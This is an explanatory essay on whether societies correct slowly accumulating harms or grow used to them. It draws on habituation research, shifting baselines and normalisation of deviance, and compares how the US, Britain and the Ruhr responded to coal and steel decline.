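# Slowly accumulating harms from technology: do societies correct them or get used to them?

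## The question and how to time a response

A slow harm is damage that builds up over years in small increments, with no single event that marks its start. Examples include city air that gets a little dirtier each winter and the decline of a steel town that loses a few hundred jobs a year. Officials have to respond to a flood or an explosion within days, but they can choose when to respond to a slow harm. Some slow harms shrank after firm laws, while others continued for decades even though people could see them. Which outcome is more common has recently become a practical question, because many people expect disruption from AI to come gradually and expect societies to correct it along the way.

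### Two expectations

One expectation is that societies correct visible harms because the people who suffer complain, vote, sue and strike, which pressures officials to act. On this view, slowness helps, because a harm that takes twenty years to build up leaves twenty years to repair it. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020) are mostly pessimistic about slow crises, but they count the time to act as a real advantage and assume that a society that shares a sense of crisis will try to respond.

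The other expectation is habituation, in which harm that comes in small steps becomes normal before anyone acts. In *Creeping environmental problems in the Aral Sea basin*, Glantz explained that a creeping problem is hardly worse today than it was yesterday, so citizens and officials never reach a day when changing course looks necessary. In the early 1960s, Soviet leaders began to divert more water from the Aral Sea's rivers to irrigate cotton. Over the next three decades, the sea dropped by about 15 metres and lost half its surface, a decline visible from space since at least the mid-1970s.

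In *Why Do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?*, Jared Diamond (2003) uses a politicians' phrase, "creeping normalcy", for the way slow change goes unnoticed. Large changes from year to year hide the trend. One summer may be three degrees hotter than the last and another four degrees cooler, while the climate warms by a small fraction of a degree a year. People also compare each year with the one before, so their idea of what is normal shifts as conditions change. Psychologists have tested in experiments whether individuals stop noticing slow change, but for whole societies the evidence has to come from the dates of historical events.

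Both expectations can hold for the same harm. Scheffer, Westley and Brock, in *Slow Response of Societies to New Problems*, built a small model in which they do. Each person is either active about a problem (+1) or passive (−1). Let $A$ be the average attitude, $h$ half the gain a person sees in acting over not acting, $c$ the cost of standing apart from everyone else, and $s$ the amount by which people differ. Then the attitude in one period follows from the attitude in the period before:

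$$A_t=\tanh\left(\frac{h_t+2cA_{t-1}}{s}\right)$$

(The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to +1.) When conformity is weak, with $2c$ smaller than $s$, public concern rises smoothly as the problem gets worse. When conformity is strong, concern stays low for longer and then jumps. With $c=s=1$, the typical person would benefit from acting, peer pressure aside, as soon as $h$ passes zero, but society stays passive until $h$ reaches about 0.53. At that point only some 15% of people are active, and if the problem gets slightly worse, the share jumps to 99%. Once people are active, they stay active until $h$ falls to about −0.53, well below the level at which they became active.

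Scheffer and colleagues did not fit the model to any actual harm. Their support for it comes largely from laboratory work on conformity. In Solomon Asch's experiment, for example, people matching lines by length erred less than 1% of the time when alone and more than a third of the time when everyone else in the room gave the wrong answer. Such experiments are decent evidence for peer pressure, but they are rather thin evidence about legislatures.

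### Four dates and a lag

Glantz listed five thresholds that a society crosses: awareness of a change, awareness that the change is a problem, awareness of a crisis, awareness of the need to act, and action. The trouble, as Glantz conceded, is that such thresholds are subjective and often identifiable only afterwards. To compare a drug epidemic with a trade shock one needs dates that somebody else could look up and dispute. Four will do:

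- Onset is the year from which the harm is visible in data, even if only in hindsight.
- Recognition is the year in which an official body or a widely accepted study names the harm and its cause.
- The first binding measure is the first law, rule or funded programme aimed at the harm itself.
- The turning point is the year in which the main measure of the harm starts a lasting fall, whatever the reason.

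The response lag is the number of years from onset to the first binding measure.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a floor varnish contains a solvent that damages kidneys. Hospital files show extra kidney disease among floor layers starting in 1960, with ten more cases each year than the year before, but nobody compares the files until much later. In 1978 a national health institute publishes a study that names the solvent, and in 1985 Parliament caps it. The extra cases keep rising until 1991, because the damage takes years to appear, and then fall to zero over the next twenty years. Onset is 1960, recognition 1978, the first binding measure 1985 and the turning point 1991. The response lag is 25 years, 18 before recognition and 7 after.

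Better medical records might have shortened the 18-year part of the delay, but the other 7 years were due to politics. Had Parliament acted in 1978, and had the later steps also come 7 years earlier, about 5,300 people would have fallen ill instead of 7,900.

A turning point does not show that the law worked. If the varnish makers had switched to a cheaper water-based product in 1980 and cases had peaked in 1984, cases would have started falling a year before the law existed.

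Researchers who have timed responses to harms use different start and end points, which partly explains why their figures differ so much. According to ASU News' *Study charts chemicals for potential health concerns* (2023), Rolf Halden of Arizona State University tracked suspect chemicals through 143,000 research papers and found that about 14 years typically pass between the first safety concerns and the height of concern and action. In *Dynamics of combatting market-driven epidemics*, Rimányi, Quick and colleagues (2024) measured the time from the first credible suspicion of harm to the peak of US consumption. They dated this period to 1912–1963 for cigarettes and 1957–1999 for sugar, and found that it lasted one to five decades across their cases.

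The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) gives a longer interval for asbestos. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported injury from asbestos dust in 1898, and the British government decided to ban white asbestos in 1998. But a ban tends to be the last binding measure, so a hundred years probably overstates the response lag. Halden's 14 years understate it, because a chemical can do damage long before anyone voices concern.

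### What "timely" can mean

A response can be called timely if it comes before most of the damage has happened. But if the 1985 cap on the solvent had ended the kidney disease overnight, every case would have come before the law, and a perfectly effective law would look late. The fair comparison is with the damage that would have followed if nobody had acted, which is always an estimate. Had the varnish stayed on sale and cases kept rising at the same pace until 2010, about 12,750 people would have fallen ill, roughly a quarter of them by 1985. By this measure the law was timely, though floor layers would probably find that hard to accept.

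The other meaning is that the response comes before the harm is irreversible, and a society can pass one test while failing the other. Diamond's lecture, as published by the website Edge, describes foxes in Tasmania. There were 32, and they had done little damage yet, but one breeding season, due to begin around July, would increase their number to 128 and make them far harder to eradicate. The government debated until about June 2002 before committing a million dollars, and Diamond thought there was a considerable risk that this was too little and too late.

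Public pressure is least reliable for irreversible harms. A shallow lake can absorb fertiliser run-off for years with no obvious change, then collapse into a murky state from which it recovers only with difficulty. In the model of Scheffer and colleagues, people respond to how serious a problem looks, and the lake looks fine until it collapses. Asbestos harm is irreversible in a different way. The cancers appear decades after exposure, so by the time the deaths are plain, many more are already on the way. When Britain decided on its ban, researchers expected 250,000 to 400,000 asbestos cancers in western Europe over the next 35 years from dust people had already breathed.

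### Five outcomes

A slow harm can end up in one of five places:

1. Nobody notices it.
2. People notice it and accept it.
3. People notice it and oppose it, but someone blocks the response.
4. Government answers with a measure that fails or moves the harm elsewhere.
5. Government corrects it, meaning that the response reduces the harm.

Diamond's lecture has an earlier, four-step version of this list: a group may fail to anticipate a problem, fail to perceive it, fail to try to solve it, or try and fail. The list above divides the failure to try, because the result is the same missing law whether people accept a harm or fight it and lose. Only not noticing and accepting are habituation, so a missing law does not prove that people got used to the harm.

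A society that fails to correct a harm has not necessarily got used to it. People may not know about the harm. Until fairly recently, for example, nobody knew that a wide range of synthetic chemicals can disrupt hormones. People may also accept a harm knowingly. Boin and colleagues point out that a society may recognise a creeping crisis and decide to live with it because so many people depend on whatever produces it, such as cheap antibiotics. Acceptance looks like a trade-off if opinion held steady from the start, and like habituation if people objected at first but stopped while the harm went on.

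Diamond explained why responses get blocked. The few who gain from a harmful practice make large, certain and immediate profits, while the many who lose would get only small and distant gains from stopping it, so mostly only the few organise. Domingo Jiménez Beltrán, then executive director of the European Environment Agency, wrote in the preface to its 2001 volume on 14 hazards that a lack of political will seemed to have mattered even more than a lack of information. Evidence of conflict, such as strikes, lawsuits, bills that died in committee and polls in which a majority wanted something done, helps distinguish a blocked response from an accepted harm.

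It also matters whose awareness of a harm counts as society's. According to the European Environment Agency's history of asbestos, a year after Deane's report a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker who said that ten people had been working in his room when he started and that he was the only one left alive. Inspectors and at least one physician had noticed the harm, but officials ignored the inspectors' reports without disputing them. Most of British society had never heard of the danger, so it would be odd to say that society had got used to it.

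Failed measures are easy to mistake for corrections, since both produce a law. Until 1971, Montana had no law requiring mining companies to clean up abandoned mines. After it passed one, companies extracted the ore and declared bankruptcy before the clean-up fell due, and the public paid billions. Harm can also shift from one place or product to another. In 1977, US dietary goals told Americans to eat less fat, and food companies brought out low-fat biscuits loaded with sugar, which Rimányi and colleagues blame for raising sugar consumption further. They call the general pattern market adaptation, in which companies under pressure move to other countries or change the product, and consumers switch to something similar.

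People can disagree about where failure ends and correction begins. Glantz distinguished measures that slow a harm's growth from those that stop it, reverse it or restore what was there before, and people who want restoration will call slower growth a failure. A reasonable test for correction is a lasting fall in the harm that can be traced to the response. By that test, the 82% fall in US cigarette sales between 1963 and 2020 is not quite enough, because the harm is lung disease, which trails smoking by decades.

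### Why these cases, and how they can mislead

Industrial decline, the China trade shock (the loss of US factory jobs to Chinese imports in the 2000s), the opioid epidemic and young people's use of social media all unfolded slowly, in public view, and left long runs of data. Trade and industrial decline are not purely technological harms, but they are among the best-measured slow harms. Coal smoke, leaded petrol and the thinning of the ozone layer belong in the comparison because governments eventually curbed all three, and including only failures would decide the answer in advance.

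Whether a harm counts as slow is a matter of judgement. In *Blindsided by Change*, Olson and Rejeski (2017) class ozone depletion as a threat that emerged fairly rapidly, unlike slow ones such as climate change. If they are right, the harms that societies corrected may include some of the quicker ones, and the speed of those harms would explain part of what looks like good government.

The larger problem is how a harm becomes known well enough to study. All 14 cases in the European Environment Agency's 2001 volume are hazards that governments wrongly treated as harmless. The editors asked industry representatives for examples of the opposite error, needless regulation, and received none they found convincing. The agency's second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), includes Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, which collected 88 alleged cases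 of needless regulation and accepted four: the 1976 US response to swine flu, and the rules on saccharin, food irradiation and a maize blight. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and in another third the science was unsettled. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the criteria behind this count label highly uncertain risks as real. The objection has force. A case counted as a false alarm only if there was high confidence that the risk did not exist, which is hard to reach for almost anything, so four is better read as a minimum.

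Neither side of that dispute counts harms that somebody stopped early, which would be the best evidence that societies correct harms. In the early 1970s the United States banned meat from sheep and goats infected with scrapie, a brain disease, from the human and animal food chain. The agency's editors suggest that this may have helped the country avoid mad cow disease. If so, the ban was a great success, but there was no American epidemic for historians to write about.

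In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, the political scientist Barbara Geddes (1990) took three well-known comparative politics studies that had selected their cases by outcome and retested their arguments on cases chosen without regard to outcome. All three conclusions changed. Selecting only successes can also distort the results. Rimányi and colleagues included only products whose consumption had fallen substantially, so their range of one to five decades leaves out any harms that never declined.

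How much selection bias matters depends on the claim. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research, attributes many disputes about the bias to disagreement over the right frame of comparison. Seven well-known harms can show how long particular responses took and what delayed them, but not how often societies correct slow harms, because nobody has a complete list of slow harms. Comparisons within a case, such as how the United States, Britain and Germany's Ruhr region responded to the decline of coal and steel, are less prone to the bias because the harm is much the same and the responses differ.

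## Whether people stop noticing slow change

Historians can only study the harms that somebody noticed. Psychologists can decide beforehand what each person will see, change it slowly or quickly, and count everyone who took part, including those who noticed nothing. Their experiments test habituation directly, though only in individuals and usually within an hour or two.

Popular accounts of habituation tend to start with a frog that jumps out of hot water but lets itself be boiled if the water warms slowly. In 1869 the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz found that ordinary frogs grew agitated and tried to escape as the water warmed, while frogs whose brains he had removed stayed put. Some researchers in the 1870s reported that intact frogs could stay still if heated very slowly. But when the zoologist Victor Hutchison heated frogs by about one degree Celsius a minute in modern experiments,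 they became more and more active and tried to get out.

### Two billion posts about the weather

The best evidence on whether people stop noticing slow change comes from their posts about the weather. In a 2019 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Frances Moore of the University of California, Davis, and three colleagues examined how long unusual weather keeps seeming unusual. According to UC Davis' *Tweets Tell Scientists How Quickly We Normalize Unusual Weather*, they used 2.18 billion geolocated Twitter posts from people in the United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They measured how remarkable a temperature was by how much people posted about the weather when it occurred. People posted most when the temperature was odd for the place and time of year, as in an unusually warm March.

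Moore and colleagues then used the fact that American counties have warmed at different rates and in different weeks of the year. For example, two counties might both have a first week of March four degrees above its old average, but it could be the first warm one in decades in one county and the seventh in a row in the other. People commented less where the same weather had come back year after year. If they had judged the weather against the long record, they would have commented equally in both counties. Moore and colleagues estimated that people base their idea of normal weather on roughly the past two to eight years.

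So short a baseline hides a steady trend almost completely. Suppose a town warms by $r$ degrees a year and its residents compare each year with the average of the previous $n$ years. The gap they perceive is then

$$g=\frac{r(n+1)}{2}$$

With warming of 0.03 degrees a year and an eight-year baseline, the gap between the current temperature and the baseline is 0.135 degrees. After fifty years the town is 1.5 degrees warmer and the gap is still 0.135 degrees. Moore and colleagues found much the same in climate projections, where temperatures rose a great deal over the century but stayed close to the recent baseline. The formula also implies that this kind of forgetting stops working when a harm speeds up, because the gap is proportional to the yearly change. If the harm starts to grow four times as fast, the gap people perceive soon becomes four times as large.

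People might stop remarking on extreme weather because they have adapted to it. They buy air conditioners or move outdoor work to the morning, and the heat does them less harm. Or they may have normalised it, so the heat hurts as much as before but no longer seems worth mentioning. Moore and colleagues distinguished the two with sentiment analysis, software that scores how positive or negative the words in a text are. If people had adapted, their mood should have recovered as extreme temperatures recurred, but it did not. They posted less about the weather, but their posts in general stayed negative, and Moore concluded that extreme temperatures still made them miserable.

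Interviews are less good at separating habituation from learning to cope. At Campi Flegrei, a volcanic area near Naples with frequent earthquakes, residents told interviewers that they now react less to earthquakes and know better what to do in one. *Psychological Distress and Resources Under Prolonged Exposure to an Environmental Threat* warns that such accounts do not establish habituation in the technical sense, since nobody measured whether residents' emotional or bodily reactions had also weakened. Some residents may instead have become better at living with earthquakes.

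Weather posts are a poor guide to politics, however. People post about what is new to them, so someone who has stopped posting about warm Marches may still know that those months are warmer than in their childhood. Because the posts cover less than three years, Moore and colleagues inferred forgetting from differences between places rather than by following people through a decade. They also did not measure votes or support for climate policy, and a population could post less about the heat every year while becoming more willing to pay to address it.

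### Baselines that shift between generations

The people in Moore's data forgot things they had lived through. A baseline can also shift because the people who remember the old conditions retire. In a one-page 1995 essay, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation in his field takes the fish stocks at the start of its career as the natural state and measures losses from there. The stocks are smaller when the next generation starts work, and that smaller size becomes the new baseline. Pauly mentioned a colleague's grandfather, who in the 1920s was annoyed by the bluefin tuna that got tangled in his mackerel nets in the Kattegat, the strait between Denmark and Sweden. Later scientists would not have thought of tuna as missing from that water.

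Pauly offered anecdotes, but others have since looked for the effect in surveys. Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues (2005), in *Rapidly shifting environmental baselines among fishers of the Gulf of California*, interviewed 108 Mexican fishers from three generations. When asked what had once been abundant and was now depleted, the old fishers named five times as many species and four times as many fishing sites as the young ones. On their best day ever, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper as young ones. Some of this difference is expected, since a man who has fished for fifty years has had more time to see things disappear, and people probably exaggerate their best days more as they age. But few of the young fishers realised that large fish had ever been common, even though older men in the same communities could have told them.

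This kind of forgetting affects how well societies correct a harm, as well as whether they notice it. A ministry may fully restore a fish stock to its level of thirty years ago and still leave a sea that an earlier generation would have called empty. A written record from before the decline would fix this problem if the ministry consulted it.

### A curve or a frozen lake

People who miss a gradual trend may notice it if it is not presented as a curve. Grace Liu, then an undergraduate at Princeton, searched the town's newspaper archives and talked to older residents about Lake Carnegie, where people used to skate. The lake had not frozen over for several years in a row, and residents felt the loss in a way they did not feel a small rise in the average winter temperature.

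Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) tested this in an experiment, reported in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*. They describe the design in *Informing the Boiling Frog*. More than 700 people saw the climate history of a fictional town, either as a plot of winter temperatures or as a record of whether the lake froze each year. The researchers matched the two data sets so that the trend was equally strong in both. People who saw the freeze record thought that climate change had affected the town more and that the temperature had changed more, even though they had not seen the temperatures. The results held up with real lakes and real temperatures.

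According to the NOMIS Foundation's *Publications in Perceived impact of climate change by NOMIS researchers* (2025), the experiments had 799 participants and the effect was 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). This is a moderate effect, meaning that a randomly chosen person who had seen the freeze record would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 61% of the time.

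Liu and colleagues then asked about 400 people whether they saw a sudden shift in the data, and in which year. Those who saw yes-or-no records were more likely to report a shift, and agreed more closely on the year. The researchers call this an illusion because the underlying change was gradual, but it was useful because it led people to see a real trend.

This suggests that how easily people overlook a slow harm depends partly on the form it takes. The closure of a steelworks is a yes-or-no event in Liu's sense, while a wage that falls behind prices by 1% a year is a curve. But rating a chart on a screen takes almost no effort, and *Informing the Boiling Frog* describes noticing as only a first step towards action. For people to see such a chart, somebody also has to keep the record and draw it.

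### Hearing the same bad news again

Most people learn of most slow harms through the news, and often see the same news many times. In *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, Pillai, Fazio and Effron tested the effect of repetition outside the laboratory. For 15 days they sent five news headlines a day to the phones of US adults. Some were invented stories of corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals, and each person received some of these more often than others. The next day, 607 participants rated how unethical the behaviour was, from 0 to 100, for eight headlines they had received and eight they had not.

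New wrongdoings scored 80.85 on average for how unethical they seemed, and repeated ones scored 79.40. Pillai and colleagues found that each repetition mattered less than the one before, with ratings falling in line with the logarithm of the number of viewings. They estimate that going from one viewing to sixteen lowers the rating by about 2.2 points, and that half of that drop comes by the fourth. In their statistical analysis, weaker anger accounted for roughly two thirds of the drop. Repetition also made the false headlines seem truer, with repeated ones scoring 51 points and new ones 47.

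Repeated exposure to a wrongdoing does seem to make people condemn it less. *Replicability and generalizability of the repeated exposure effect on moral condemnation* (Orchinik, Bhui and Rand, 2025) found this again for fake news in a registered report, a format in which a journal accepts the study design before data collection. But the effect is small, about half the size found in earlier laboratory studies, and people still thought the repeated wrongdoings were very wrong. A fall of one or two points in a hundred can hardly explain why a country tolerates something for thirty years. Pillai and colleagues think the effect could add up across millions of social media users, which is possible, but they did not test this.

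*Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation* (Brady and Effron, 2025) argued that hearing about a wrong repeatedly weakens people's emotional response but also suggests to them that the wrong is notorious and that many others condemn it. In one experiment, repetition on its own reduced condemnation. In another, the researchers showed people that each repeated story had drawn over a million negative reactions, and condemnation no longer fell, although the emotional response still weakened. This result fits the model of peer pressure by Scheffer and colleagues. Outrage fatigue is a broader idea, that people worn down by one injustice after another give up on resisting. It has not been studied much, according to Scientific American's *Outrage Fatigue Is Real. These Tips May Help*.

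### Getting used to causing harm

All of these people suffered a harm or read about one. The people who cause a harm may get used to it too, and they are often the ones who could stop it.

Neil Garrett and colleagues studied this in 2016 with jars of pennies. *The slippery slope of dishonesty* (Engelmann and Fehr, 2016) describes the experiment. A volunteer saw a large, clear photograph of a jar and advised a partner, who had a worse picture, on how much money it held. The partner was secretly working with the researchers. In some rounds the volunteer earned more if the partner's guess was accurate. In others the volunteer earned more if the guess was too high, and believed the partner did not know this.

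CORDIS's *The more you lie, the easier it gets* describes a study in which 80 volunteers typically misstated a value by around £1 at first and by around £8 at the end of 60 rounds. The lies grew when they benefited the volunteer, but did not grow significantly when they helped only the volunteer's partner. Twenty-five people took part inside a brain scanner. The response of their amygdala, a region involved in emotion, weakened as they went on lying, and a larger drop predicted a larger increase in the next lie.

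Nobody measured whether participants felt less guilty as their lying grew. Engelmann and Fehr wanted later researchers to track bodily arousal and ask people about their feelings. The growth in lying may also depend on the rules of the game. In the first experiment of *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, dishonesty tended to decline over time. One possible reason is that this experiment paid for all correct rounds, while Garrett and colleagues paid for one round chosen at random. The evidence that feelings fade with repetition is firmer for physical risk. *The psychology of escalating risk* describes an experiment in which 160 people walked along a virtual plank suspended in mid-air. With repetition they took greater risks and felt less about them, and those whose emotions faded most increased their risks most steeply.

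Organisations can go through something similar even when nobody in them is lying. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called it the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her history of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing seven astronauts. Rubber seals in the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets were supposed to stay undamaged. Engineers found damage on one after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, studied it and judged the risk acceptable. The damage came back on later flights, sometimes worse, but each time the shuttle had returned safely, so they widened the range of damage they counted as normal. Vaughan found that they mostly followed the rules, writing up the anomalies and taking them through the formal reviews.

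The people whose posts Moore studied forgot, but these engineers had the whole record in front of them, so keeping good data does not by itself prevent habituation. Not everyone had got used to the danger, however. On the evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against flying in the forecast cold, and their managers overruled them. The disaster therefore began with habituation, but the final decision to launch was closer to a blocked response.

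### When a problem becomes rarer

There is also evidence that people become stricter as a problem shrinks. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 Harvard students a thousand dots, one at a time, ranging in colour from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some students, half the dots came from the blue end throughout. For the others, the share of blue dots fell in steps from 50% to 6% after the first 200, and these students began calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

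The same effect appeared in more serious judgments. When threatening faces became rare, people judged more of the neutral faces to be threatening. When unethical research proposals became rare, people acting as an ethics board rejected more of the ambiguous ones. In the dot experiments, warning people that blue dots would become rarer did not remove the effect, and neither did offering $10 to the five most consistent participants.

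When a harm is already declining, people do the reverse of getting used to it. Once the worst cases are gone, they object to milder ones and may believe that nothing has improved. Levari and colleagues suggest that this is one reason most people think the world is getting worse. If legislators judge the same way, a first success against pollution would make them more demanding about what remains, but nobody has run that experiment on legislators.

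When a harm is growing, however, the same habit of comparison works in the other direction. Levari and colleagues also raised the share of blue dots from 6% to 50%, and the students became less likely to call an in-between dot blue. A rise in serious cases could likewise make moderate ones look ordinary. So the study is good evidence that people do not relax when a problem becomes rarer, but it gives little reason to expect them to stay alert to a problem that is getting worse.

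Another of the experiments fits poorly with the frog story, in which the frog dies because the water heats slowly. Levari and colleagues reduced the share of blue dots gradually for some students and abruptly for others, and the two groups changed their judgements by about the same amount. This suggests that people's standards depend on what they have seen recently, whether the change was slow or sudden. The comparison involved only 37 students and a falling number of blue dots, so it does not settle the matter for harms that grow over decades.

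Later work has qualified the result. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) compared it with a well-established finding from visual search, that people miss more of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. According to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of how people recognise cancerous blood cells, rarity can bias judgement in either direction, depending partly on whether people are told after each answer if they were right. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* reports that Levari's effect also appeared, but was small, when people judged what counts as mental illness.

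### From noticing less to doing less

None of these experiments includes a government. Habituation can explain why a law was never passed only if people notice the harm less, they then complain less, and officials do less because they receive fewer complaints. Researchers have tested the first step fairly well but have barely tested the other two.

People reset their idea of normal weather within about eight years, which is quick enough to hide most of the change that happens over a generation. It is much harder to make them think a known wrong is less wrong, and even seeing a headline about it sixteen times has little effect. So if habituation delays laws, it probably does so mainly because people stop paying attention, and much less because they come to approve. That would be fairly good news, since attention is easier to restore than disapproval, and Liu and colleagues partly restored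 it with a chart.

Average attention may not matter much. Moore and colleagues measured what millions of people mentioned in passing, but a law may need only a few hundred people who keep raising the subject and officials who keep their own measurements. A health ministry that compares this year's deaths with those of 1990 has a fixed baseline, whatever the public remembers. But the fisheries scientists Pauly described also had measurements, and they still chose a convenient starting year.

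Governments can also do nothing about harms that people notice. Falling concern in polls may not be due to habituation, because concern also falls when other issues crowd it out of politics. A town that has lost its steelworks is a useful test, because everyone who lives there must have noticed.

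## Industrial decline in the United States, Britain and the Ruhr

If governments act late mainly because people stop noticing a harm, coal and steel towns should have had help quickly, because their job losses were easy to see. This section compares the steel and coal towns of the United States, the coalfields of Britain, and the Ruhr, a cluster of industrial cities in western Germany. All three faced cheaper competitors and machines that needed fewer workers, but their governments responded very differently.

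### Youngstown and the American coalfields

In the middle of the twentieth century, the steel town of Youngstown, Ohio, had well over 150,000 residents, above-average wages and one of the highest rates of home ownership in the country. On 19 September 1977 the Youngstown Sheet and Tube Company shut its works there. It laid off about 4,100 people according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2015), or 5,000 according to WFMJ's *Youngstown remembers "Black Monday"* (2017). Five major mills in the area closed over the next four years. The journalist Guerrieri (2017) put the loss at 50,000 jobs within five years and the city's remaining population at under 65,000.

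The decline was gradual, although locals call the day of the first closure Black Monday. The company blamed falling profits and foreign competition, problems that had been building for years, and the area went on losing jobs long after that day.

People objected almost at once. The American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *The Domino Effect of Plant Closures in the Rust Belt* (1978) is the transcript of a news programme from the following year, when another 6,100 local steelworkers were at risk of losing their jobs. Three congressmen had just introduced a bill to lend workers and community groups money to take over plants that distant corporations were closing as unprofitable. The bill did not become law.

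The federal government helped the steel companies. In 1978 the Carter administration set a reference price for imported steel and promised quick investigations of anything sold below it, and in 1984 the Reagan administration began negotiating with exporting countries to limit their shipments. Neither measure brought Youngstown's mills back. Laid-off workers who could show that they had lost their jobs because of imports could apply for Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme created in 1962.

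The first general law about closures, the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act of 1988, required most employers with 100 or more workers to give 60 days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff. President Reagan had vetoed a trade bill that included a notice rule, but when Congress passed the rule separately, he let it become law without signing it. Under this law, the Youngstown workers would have had until about 18 November 1977 to look for other jobs or put off buying a car. That would have helped somewhat, but 60 days is not much time to find work in a town where the other mills are closing too.

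American coal mining shrank with less publicity. Employment rose from 140,600 in 1969 to 263,600 in 1979, after two oil shocks had raised energy prices. Coal prices then began a long fall, and employment dropped to 151,200 in 1990 and 80,400 in 2000. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) compares later losses to Chinese imports with this decline.

They measured how exposed each commuting zone (a group of counties that forms one local labour market) was to coal's decline by combining the zone's share of jobs in coal in 1980 with the fall in coal employment in other states over the next twenty years. Leaving out the zone's own state keeps purely local troubles out of the measure. They then compared employment in more and less exposed zones, adjusting for differences in education, manufacturing and other characteristics.

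By 2006, the employment rate in a zone more exposed than 95% of the others had fallen 0.32 percentage points further than in a typical zone, a difference of about 320 jobs for every 100,000 people of working age. The effect is small partly because losses in a single mining valley are averaged over a whole commuting zone. But it lasted a long time, and the estimated gap was widest in 2003, more than twenty years after the decline began. After 2006 the employment estimates are too imprecise to show whether the gap closed, but pay per worker was still nearly 1% further behind in 2019.

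Economists had generally expected people to leave places like these for places with jobs, spreading the loss thinly across the country. Population in the coal zones barely responded for two decades, and a statistically clear fall appears only in comparisons that run past 2016. Autor and colleagues describe this kind of adjustment as "slow and sclerotic". Most of the original miners had fewer working years left than the labour market would have taken to repair the damage.

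### Britain's missing unemployed

British coal mining employed 1.1 million people at its peak in 1913, about 450,000 in the mid-1960s and 237,000 in 1980. The state owned the industry, so each closure was a government decision that people could fight. In 1984 the miners went on strike against closures and lost after a year. Between 1984 and 1997, 170,000 men in England lost jobs in the industry, equal to a quarter of all male employment in the coalfields. The last substantial deep mine, Kellingley in Yorkshire, closed in December 2015.

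Official unemployment in the coalfields was no higher in the 1990s than when the pits were working, though it should have risen sharply. Times Higher Education reported an official rate of 10 to 15% in pit villages, while Stephen Fothergill and Christina Beatty of Sheffield Hallam University thought the real rate among men could be 30%. Most of the men missing from the official figures were on incapacity benefits, which the state pays to people too ill or disabled to work.

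*The Long Shadow of Job Loss* (Beatty and Fothergill, 2020) describes how this happened. A miner of 50 with a bad back and damaged lungs, for example, can hang on while the pit is open, perhaps in lighter work. When it closes, he competes for a few jobs against younger and fitter men, and employers choose them. His doctor can truthfully certify that he is ill. Incapacity benefit pays more than unemployment benefit and does not require him to look for work, so he claims it and drops out of the unemployment figures.

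The effect then spreads beyond the miners. A healthier ex-miner takes the warehouse job that a local woman with arthritis would otherwise have got, and she claims incapacity benefit. When a miner on the benefit reaches pension age, his claim ends, but the town still has too few jobs, so someone else in poor health goes without one. Beatty and Fothergill found economic inactivity still high after many of the ex-miners had retired, and concluded that one generation was passing it on to the next.

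Parliament had designed the benefit for people too ill to work, but it ended up supporting whole districts that had lost their industry. Nobody had to decide on this change, because the miner, his doctor and the benefits office each applied the ordinary rules correctly. Ministers had little reason to look closely, since the unemployment figures were improving.

Beatty, Fothergill and their colleagues call the extra claimants the hidden unemployed. To estimate their number, the researchers compare each area with the parts of Britain that are close to full employment, and adjust for differences in health. If $c$ is the share of working-age adults in an area who claim incapacity benefits, $f$ the share in a fully employed area and $d$ the extra claims that worse health would produce anyway, then the hidden unemployed are

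$$H=c-f-d$$

In September 2023, $c$ was 11.3% in the coalfields and 5.8% in prosperous South East England. With the South East as the benchmark, hidden unemployment in the coalfields could be at most 5.5% of working-age adults, and the health adjustment lowers that limit further.

In Britain, the number of people claiming incapacity benefits rose from around 750,000 at the end of the 1970s to more than 2.5 million in the early 2000s. Beatty and Fothergill estimated that 1.15 million of the claimants in 2002 and 760,000 in 2017 were hidden unemployed. Beatty, Fothergill and Gore (2022), in *The Real Level of Unemployment 2022*, put the figure at 790,000.

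Incapacity claims surged only after the jobs went, during years when the nation's health was slowly improving, so illness alone probably doesn't explain them. Mining ruins lungs and backs, and old industrial areas have always had worse health, but that was true before the closures too. Benefit rules also matter, and Beatty and Fothergill attribute part of the later fall in claims to stricter medical assessments and entitlements. But the rules were national, and the highest claim rates were mostly in places that had lost their industry, so generous or easily obtained benefits are unlikely to be the whole explanation either. *The persistence of hidden unemployment among incapacity claimants* (Beatty and Fothergill, 2023) argues that the claims are legitimate, and that many of the claimants would still have been working in a fully employed economy.

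The harm largely disappeared from the official unemployment figures, the statistic that most people watched. The figures were consistent enough over time, but they no longer counted many of the people without work.

Beatty and Fothergill published their study of the coalfield labour market in 1996. A new Labour government took office in 1997 and appointed a Coalfields Task Force. The task force used Sheffield Hallam University's map of the coalfields and reported in 1998. Money for site clearance, new business premises and community projects followed. The research may have helped, but the election probably mattered more, since people in many mining towns were loyal Labour voters.

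### The coalfields forty years after the strike

*The State of the Coalfields 2024* (Fothergill, Gore and Leather) reports that contractors have cleared most of the pit sites and grassed over the spoil heaps. The number of jobs in the former coalfields rose by 220,000 between 2012 and 2022, more than the coal industry had lost since the 1984–85 strike. Warehouses now employ about 176,000 people there, nearly as many as the mines did just before the strike.

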